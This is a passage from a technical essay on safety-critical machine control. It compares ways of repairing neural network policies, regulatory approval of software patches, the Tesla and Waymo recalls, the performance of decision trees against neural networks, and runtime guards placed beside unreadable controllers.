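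These are very good results, but the method guarantees nothing outside the slices. It changes the weights as little as possible, but even a small change can alter some decisions far from the repair. On an image-recognition network, the same method reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with 8 to 15 for fine-tuning.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) offers a stronger guarantee outside the repaired region. Its method, REASSURE, keeps the original network and adds a small patch network whose output quickly fades to zero outside the faulty region. With suitable settings, the repaired network's output stays the same in every linear piece that doesn't touch the region. The output can change slightly next to the region, but every piece that met the specification still meets it. Later patches also can't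 undo earlier ones. Adding a new test at the top of a decision tree gives an engineer a similar guarantee.

All of these guarantees require somebody to know which inputs the controller handles wrongly and what it should output instead. When nobody has a model of the system's motion, a monitor can search for faults while the system runs. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, did this for a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. They trained a second network alongside the policy to act as a barrier function. Such a function must be at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and once it is at least 0 during a run, it must never become negative. If all three conditions hold everywhere, the drone can't reach an unsafe state.

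The monitor flags states where one of the conditions fails, often before anything dangerous happens, and both networks then train on those states. The repair raised the share of time the drone was safe from 93.99% to 99.13%, compared with 96.61% when the monitor flagged only actual safety violations. The repaired drone was still in danger 0.87% of the time, which is far too often for delivering parcels. Yu and colleagues state that the repaired policy is not guaranteed to be correct and could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen.

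Newer methods use verification when training neural policies. König and colleagues cite three from 2022 to 2024, which train on a verifier's counterexamples and penalize violations or poor verified bounds.

The table compares what each kind of repair guarantees.

| Repair | In the repaired region | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| New test in front of a tree or network | The action that the engineer wrote | Every decision stays the same |
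| Smallest change to one layer (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | Correct outputs at the chosen points or regions | No guarantee |
| Added patch network (REASSURE) | Correct outputs | No change away from the region, and no new violations next to it |
| Further training of a tree (König and colleagues) | A closed-loop proof, if the verifier succeeds | No guarantee about reward |
| Retraining on a monitor's warnings (Yu and colleagues) | No guarantee | No guarantee |
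| Replay-tested patch (Xie and colleagues) | Improvement on the replayed connections | Limited losses on the replayed connections |

Further training of a tree is the only repair here that depends on a readable form, and the only one meant to yield a proof for the closed loop. The repairs in the first three rows address single decisions, so an engineer who uses one still has to redo the proof that the system stays safe over time.

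### Getting a change approved

How much approval a patch needs depends on the industry. US aviation has a simpler approval process for minor changes, which are those with no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Under DO-178C, engineers should also analyse what a software change affects and repeat the relevant checks. For a small decision tree, they can list the changed branches, the requirements behind them and the tests to run again, but after retraining a network it is hard to argue that any earlier test still counts.

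Carmakers in the US certify their own vehicles and can send out new software without asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first. Once a company decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must report the defect within five working days. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, regulators approve the company's process for managing updates, and the company needs further approval for any update that affects something the vehicle's original approval covered.

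The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, sets the results each change must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release changes that follow the approved plan without a new application. Other changes generally have to go through the usual process. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in service.

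For the heater with 30-second readings, such a plan could let engineers set the threshold anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees, provided the set calculation still shows that the room stays between 19 and 21. An authority could check the whole permitted range in advance, because the same calculation applies to every threshold in it.

A plan for a neural network can't usually list the permitted policies so neatly. It has to describe the new training data, the training method and the tests that the new network must pass. The FDA's scheme allows this, so an authority can approve changes in advance even when the policy isn't readable. A readable policy lets the authority approve a known set of policies instead of a procedure for producing a new network.

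### Release, and two vehicle recalls

Even an approved patch can fail in service, so engineers often release it to a few machines first and keep the old version ready. If the patch adds a branch to a decision tree, they can count how often the machines use that branch and check what happened each time. If the original fault appeared once in 10,000 hours on average, they need about 30,000 hours without it to be 95% confident that it has become rarer.

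Tesla's January 2022 recall concerned a rule, readable by anyone, that let its "Full Self-Driving" test software pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the car did this only if the driver had enabled the feature, the junction had stop signs on every approach, all the roads had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less, visibility was good, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

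Tesla's software was following its rule, but its designers had chosen a rule that let the car keep moving where the law requires drivers to stop. Reading the rule was enough to see the problem. The patch was also simple, because Tesla only had to switch the feature off with a software update.

A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same test software. The faults in the recall report included entering junctions with stop signs without stopping completely. Removing the written permission for rolling stops hadn't ensured that the cars always stopped, though the report doesn't establish that the first patch failed, and the cause may have been different.

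In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 driverless taxis after some had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a video showed one of the taxis driving around a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo reported that it had already updated all the recalled vehicles by 17 November. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, and said that five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about earlier software changes.

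The district reported further violations after the recall, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. According to its preliminary report on one incident that month, a taxi stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether the school bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus. Editing the rule for school buses would not have corrected that answer, but engineers could change how much the taxi relies on remote workers' answers.

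We can't tell from these cases whether a readable policy is easier to patch, because neither company ran a second fleet with the same fault and a different form of policy. Recall reports describe what the vehicles did and which version corrects it, but include little about how the software makes decisions. A single update can also change the perception system, the driving policy and the instructions for remote staff. Since the number of violations also depends on how many school buses the taxis meet and how many of those buses have cameras, even a clear fall after an update wouldn't show which change was responsible.

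## Choosing between an inspectable policy and a monitored neural network

Even if an engineer can extract a readable policy, prove it safe and certify it, the neural network may still be the better choice. The seventh premise of the argument for inspectable policies was that their benefits outweigh the drawbacks of conversion, even when the alternative is to keep the network and monitor it. This often holds for simple control tasks, where a small tree can perform about as well as a network. On harder tasks, such as making a robot walk, a tree tends to lose much of the network's performance or grow too large to read. Adding a small, readable guard alongside the network may then be a better use of effort.

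### What a tree costs in performance

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a neural network that controlled half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run as fast as it can. The tree scored 4,014 points, only 4% fewer than the network's 4,189, but with 9,757 nodes it was too large for a person to read.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which König and colleagues later used to learn trees without imitating a network. Its trees had about 50 nodes on average. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) used the older method of extracting trees from trained networks, and its trees had up to 1,024 leaves. The table compares the average scores of trees from each paper with those of a network from the same paper. Higher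 scores are better, even when they are negative.

| Task | Tree, about 50 nodes | Network | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 488 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −80 | −72 | −86 | −84 |
| Car in the valley | 94 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 | −207 | −174 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | 241 | 233 | 149 |
| Swimmer | not tested | not tested | 355 | 355 |
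| Half-cheetah | not tested | not tested | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | not tested | not tested | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On cart-pole, Acrobot and mountain car, a decision tree performs almost as well as a neural network. Lunar lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, counts as solved at 200 points. The large tree passes that threshold, but the small one falls far short. The large tree also beat the network it was compared with, but that network was weak, since Marton and colleagues' network scored 241.

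The losses on the two robots are 44% and 54%. The walking robot's tree also had widely varying scores, with an average of 1,815 points and a standard deviation of 1,061.

On half-cheetah, the newer tree scored about 1,000 points more than Bastani and colleagues' 2018 tree with roughly a fifth of the nodes, although the two papers may have used different versions of the task. The gap between tree and network still widened, because the network's score rose much more. A loss of 4% can therefore mean that the tree is good or that the network is weak, so an engineer should compare a tree with the best network available.

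The way the researchers extracted the tree may also account for part of the newer loss. They fitted it to examples collected from the network, apparently without running the tree to find the states where it goes wrong. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate networks and found that this simple imitation did worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. Better predicates also help. Kohler and colleagues (2024) let each test compare the difference between two variables with a number, and their 64-node programs matched the networks on half-cheetah and Swimmer. The same programs failed on Walker2d and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, so walking and hopping seem to be harder for trees than running.

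A smaller tree can sometimes keep most of the performance. On a version of lunar lander with continuous thrust, the 2026 pruning method reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the tree's score fell from 90% of the network's to 78%. But at 116 leaves, it was only 52%. Scores varied so much between landings that some of this unevenness is probably noise, so an engineer who picks the best-scoring size should test it again on new landings.

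### Is the trade-off real?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume, without measuring, that interpretable models are less accurate. She wrote that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful variables. A readable model also helps analysts notice problems in their data, so it can end up more accurate than the model it replaces. Her main examples were single predictions, such as whether a person will be arrested again.

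Rudin extended the argument to control in 2022 with Yishay Mansour and Michal Moshkovitz. They proved that a small decision tree whose predicates are weighted sums can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Kohler and colleagues objected in 2025 that the proof assumes such a tree is interpretable, although weighted sums can be hard to read.

Some results in control support Rudin. The 64-node programs of 2024 matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. Marton and colleagues' trees scored 0.953, and their network 0.760, on a grid game where the player must find a gap in a stream of lava. Marton and colleagues note that trees suit problems made of categories, such as whether a square contains lava, and may not be ideal for physical relationships.

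Walking robots are the clearest evidence against extending her argument to all of control. Several joints have to move together by amounts that depend smoothly on one another, and a simple tree can only approximate this with many separate leaves. Large numbers of inputs also cause trouble. None of the small policies from 2025, which included neural networks as well as trees, solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables. The type of policy that offered the best compromise varied by task. It was a small network for lunar lander and a tree for Pong.

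The threshold for calling a task solved can also be low. Kohler and colleagues counted half-cheetah as solved at 3,000 points, about a third of what the network in the table earned. A factory would not accept a controller that cost a robot two thirds of its speed.

A tree can control a system less smoothly than a neural network, which the score doesn't measure. If each leaf holds one fixed action, the controller jumps between a few levels of force. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that such a tree doesn't hold a pole exactly upright, whereas a neural network does, and proposes measuring how far the pole swings and how often the force changes direction. Frequent reversals can wear out a motor even if the pole never falls. Engineers can reduce them by putting a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action. Bastani and colleagues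 did this for their stable cart-pole controller, which had only three nodes.

A network's score can also make it look better than it is. In another of Marton and colleagues' grid games, the goal was always in the same corner. Their tree scored well, but reading it showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When they moved the goal or the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did unreadable policies. A new tree trained on random layouts solved the changed game. Moving the goal could have revealed the same fault in a network, but somebody would have had to think of that test.

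Rudin's practical advice is therefore better supported than the general claim. An engineer should try the readable policy first and measure any loss of performance on the actual machine's task, because results on other tasks predict it poorly.

### When the inputs come from a camera

All the successful Atari trees had help locating objects. Kohler and colleagues read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so their programs never had to find a ball in an image. A real machine has no such memory, and if a neural network estimates the positions from a camera instead, nobody can inspect that part of the controller.

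The aircraft that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed shows how little a readable policy may then explain. A neural network looks at the runway and estimates p, the distance from the centre line, and θ, the error in the aircraft's heading. The steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

This rule is easy to understand. If the aircraft is 3 metres to one side of the centre and pointing straight ahead, φ is −2.22, which steers it back. If the network mistakenly estimates that the aircraft is 3 metres to the other side, the rule correctly applies that wrong estimate to give φ = +2.22, and the aircraft steers towards the edge of the runway.

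Engineers can still check the rule itself, and they can prove a conditional statement about the closed loop, for example that the aircraft stays on the runway if p is always accurate to within 1 metre and θ to within 2 degrees. Such a proof gives the builders of the camera system an accuracy requirement to meet. But nobody can prove that the system meets it for every real image.

In the runway analysis, the network that generates the images has two extra inputs to represent variation in the surroundings. To make the analysis feasible, earlier researchers had shrunk the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey. A proof based on this generator covers only the images the generator can produce, so it may leave out conditions such as glare on a wet runway.

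Testing on real images gives only a weak statistical bound. If 10,000 independent images show no error above the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate still allows an average of one bad estimate every 56 minutes at one image per second. Consecutive camera images are also far from independent, so a long recording of one sunny afternoon provides much less evidence than its number of images suggests. A separate sensor, such as satellite positioning, can catch some of the remaining errors if the machine compares the two estimates and slows down when they disagree.

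Some researchers also accept neural networks for the controller's low-level actions and make only the high-level choices readable. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that have a separate network for each skill in a game, such as surfacing or shooting in Seaquest, and a short set of rules to choose among them. One rule sends the submarine to the surface when its oxygen is low. This avoids the enormous trees that come from choosing every small movement by rule, and the paper reports scores competitive with ordinary networks. A reader can check when the controller decides to surface, but not whether the surfacing network will take the submarine up. In one version, several rules can apply at once and another network picks between them, so the rules only narrow the choice. These experiments, too, give the controller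 the objects' positions directly.

### Putting a guard beside the network

Instead of replacing the network, engineers can leave it unread and check each action before the machine carries it out:

1. The network reads the state and proposes an action.
2. A guard calculates whether the machine could still be kept safe after that action.
3. If it could, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise, the guard substitutes a safe one.

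A shield is a guard that replaces single actions. Another design, often called runtime assurance, hands control to a simple backup controller when the network gets too close to danger and returns it once the danger has passed.

The worst-case braking formula for the cruise-control car is already enough to build a shield. With both cars at speed 4 and a required distance of 5 metres, the formula allows acceleration only if the gap is more than 27 metres, and neutral only if it is more than 15. At 20 metres, the shield therefore replaces a proposal to accelerate with neutral and leaves any other proposal unchanged.

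The shield's guarantee holds because the formula allows an action only if the car could still brake safely afterwards, so braking is always a safe option one second later. The proof does not depend on the network, so engineers can retrain the network every week, or replace it, without repeating the proof. This removes much of the advantage that trees have when a policy needs frequent patches.

The 11-node tree that keeps every allowed action could serve as this shield. A determinised tree would not be useful for this, because it allows only one action in each state and so leaves the network no choice.

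The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The car has to start in a state from which braking is safe. The sensors have to be accurate, or the formula has to include their largest error. The front car must not brake harder than the maximum set in the model, and the shield has to finish its calculation before the action is due. A shield also needs a model of the system, so it doesn't help an engineer who has no model to base a proof on.

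Each of these assumptions makes the shield more cautious. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 3 metres, the shield must block acceleration at any measured gap up to 30 metres instead of 27. Most of these interventions are unnecessary, because the front car will rarely brake at full strength in the next second.

When the specification is tight, the guard can end up determining almost every action. Suppose a neural network is trained to heat a room when electricity is cheap, while a guard keeps the temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. If the room warms or cools by 1 degree per minute and the controller acts once a minute, heating is safe only at 20 degrees or below and cooling only at 20 or above, so the network's output affects the action only at exactly 20 degrees. If the controller acts every 30 seconds, the output affects the action between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. A thermometer that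 can be wrong by half a degree eliminates that range again. Engineers should do this calculation before training a network, because one that the guard almost always overrides isn't worth training.

Guards that rely on a statistical alarm, such as a detector for unusual camera images, can also intervene too often. If the controller makes one decision per second and the alarm goes off falsely once in 10,000 decisions, there is a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If real danger arises once in 1,000 hours, the guard intervenes needlessly about 360 times for every time it is needed. Passengers will not put up with a car that brakes hard for no reason several times a day, and operators may switch the guard off.

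### Guards in aviation

ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this design for aircraft. It first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision covers aircraft more generally. A monitor watches a complex function that engineers can't fully verify and switches to a recovery function if the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so they need the strongest evidence.

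*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) describes a demonstration based on F3269 for a neural network that taxis an aircraft. The demonstration system used several different monitors and kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

The US Air Force has more experience with a guard for human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares an F-16's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force began to introduce it on F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots. The system works even though nobody can read a pilot's policy either. Its designers considered staying out of the pilot's way more important than preventing every crash, so it waits until almost the last moment. That works partly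 because the ground doesn't move. A guard against other aircraft or pedestrians has to intervene earlier, to allow for what they might do next.

With a guard in place, the case for an inspectable policy applies to the guard rather than the main controller. The guard suits a readable form better because it only has to keep the machine safe, not make it fast or efficient. The 3-node tree that always brakes is a bad cruise controller but could be a reasonable backup. Reviewers can read it, engineers can prove it safe using a model that includes the brakes and sensors, and assessors can trace it to requirements.

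The guard also has the weaknesses of readable rules. MCAS was a short rule that overrode pilots because of one false sensor reading, and a guard that relies on a single sensor can do the same. If the guard uses the same camera network as the main controller, one bad estimate can cause errors in both. Braking is a safe backup only where stopping is safe, which it isn't on a railway crossing or in flight.

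### Explaining the network with a surrogate tree

Another option is to keep the network in the machine and extract a decision tree only as an explanation. People can read this surrogate, and extracting it doesn't reduce performance, but the machine doesn't follow it.

Researchers usually measure how often a surrogate and its network choose the same action, but this agreement predicts performance as poorly here as it did for the traffic-light formulas. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, a simple statistical model agreed with a network for Ms. Pac-Man 82.9% of the time but played badly. In another game, RoadRunner, a tree agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time but played better than the network.

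Even very high agreement isn't enough for safety. If a surrogate matches the network in 99.9% of the states the machine visits, and dangerous states make up 0.05% of them, the two could disagree in every dangerous state. The policy that always goes left in Bastani and colleagues' constructed example would agree with the original 99.7% of the time over 300 steps and still earn no reward.

A surrogate can also suggest faults that the network doesn't have. Anyone who read Bastani and colleagues' tree for simplified Pong as an explanation of the network would have blamed the network for a fault that only the tree had. A fault that only the network has is more dangerous, because nobody would look for it.

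Rudin makes a similar objection. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. If it doesn't, they can't be sure which parts to believe.

Surrogates are still useful for deciding what to test in the network. If a surrogate tree for Pong uses the height of the opponent's paddle, an engineer can change that height while leaving the ball where it is, and see whether the network's own action changes. To use the tree as support for a safety claim about the network, the engineer needs a proof that the two produce the same actions in the relevant states. An exact conversion can provide that proof for some small networks. Without such a proof, the engineer should prove the claim about the network directly or install the tree as the controller.

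### A decision table

The table below combines the main considerations. "Measurements" are inputs from ordinary sensors, such as speeds and temperatures. A "small" policy is one that a person can read as a whole and that loses little performance, and a "large" one fails at least one of these conditions. Nobody has tested the table's recommendations as a set, so they are starting points for a particular project.

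| Inputs | Best readable policy | Model of the system | Consequence of failure | Patches | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Small | Available | Serious | Rare or frequent | Install the readable policy and prove the closed loop safe |
| Measurements | Small | None | Minor | Frequent | Install the readable policy and run regression tests after each edit |
| Measurements | Large | Available | Serious | Rare or frequent | Keep the network behind a readable guard, and prove the guard safe |
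| Measurements | Large | None | Minor | Frequent | Keep the network and put replay-tested rules in front of it |
| Camera images | Small, once a network supplies positions | Available | Serious | Rare | Install the readable policy, with a guard that uses a separate sensor |
| Camera images | Large | Available | Serious | Frequent | Keep the network behind a guard that uses a separate sensor |
| Either | Small or large | None | Serious | Rare or frequent | Install neither yet; build a model, or restrict the machine until a failure would be minor |
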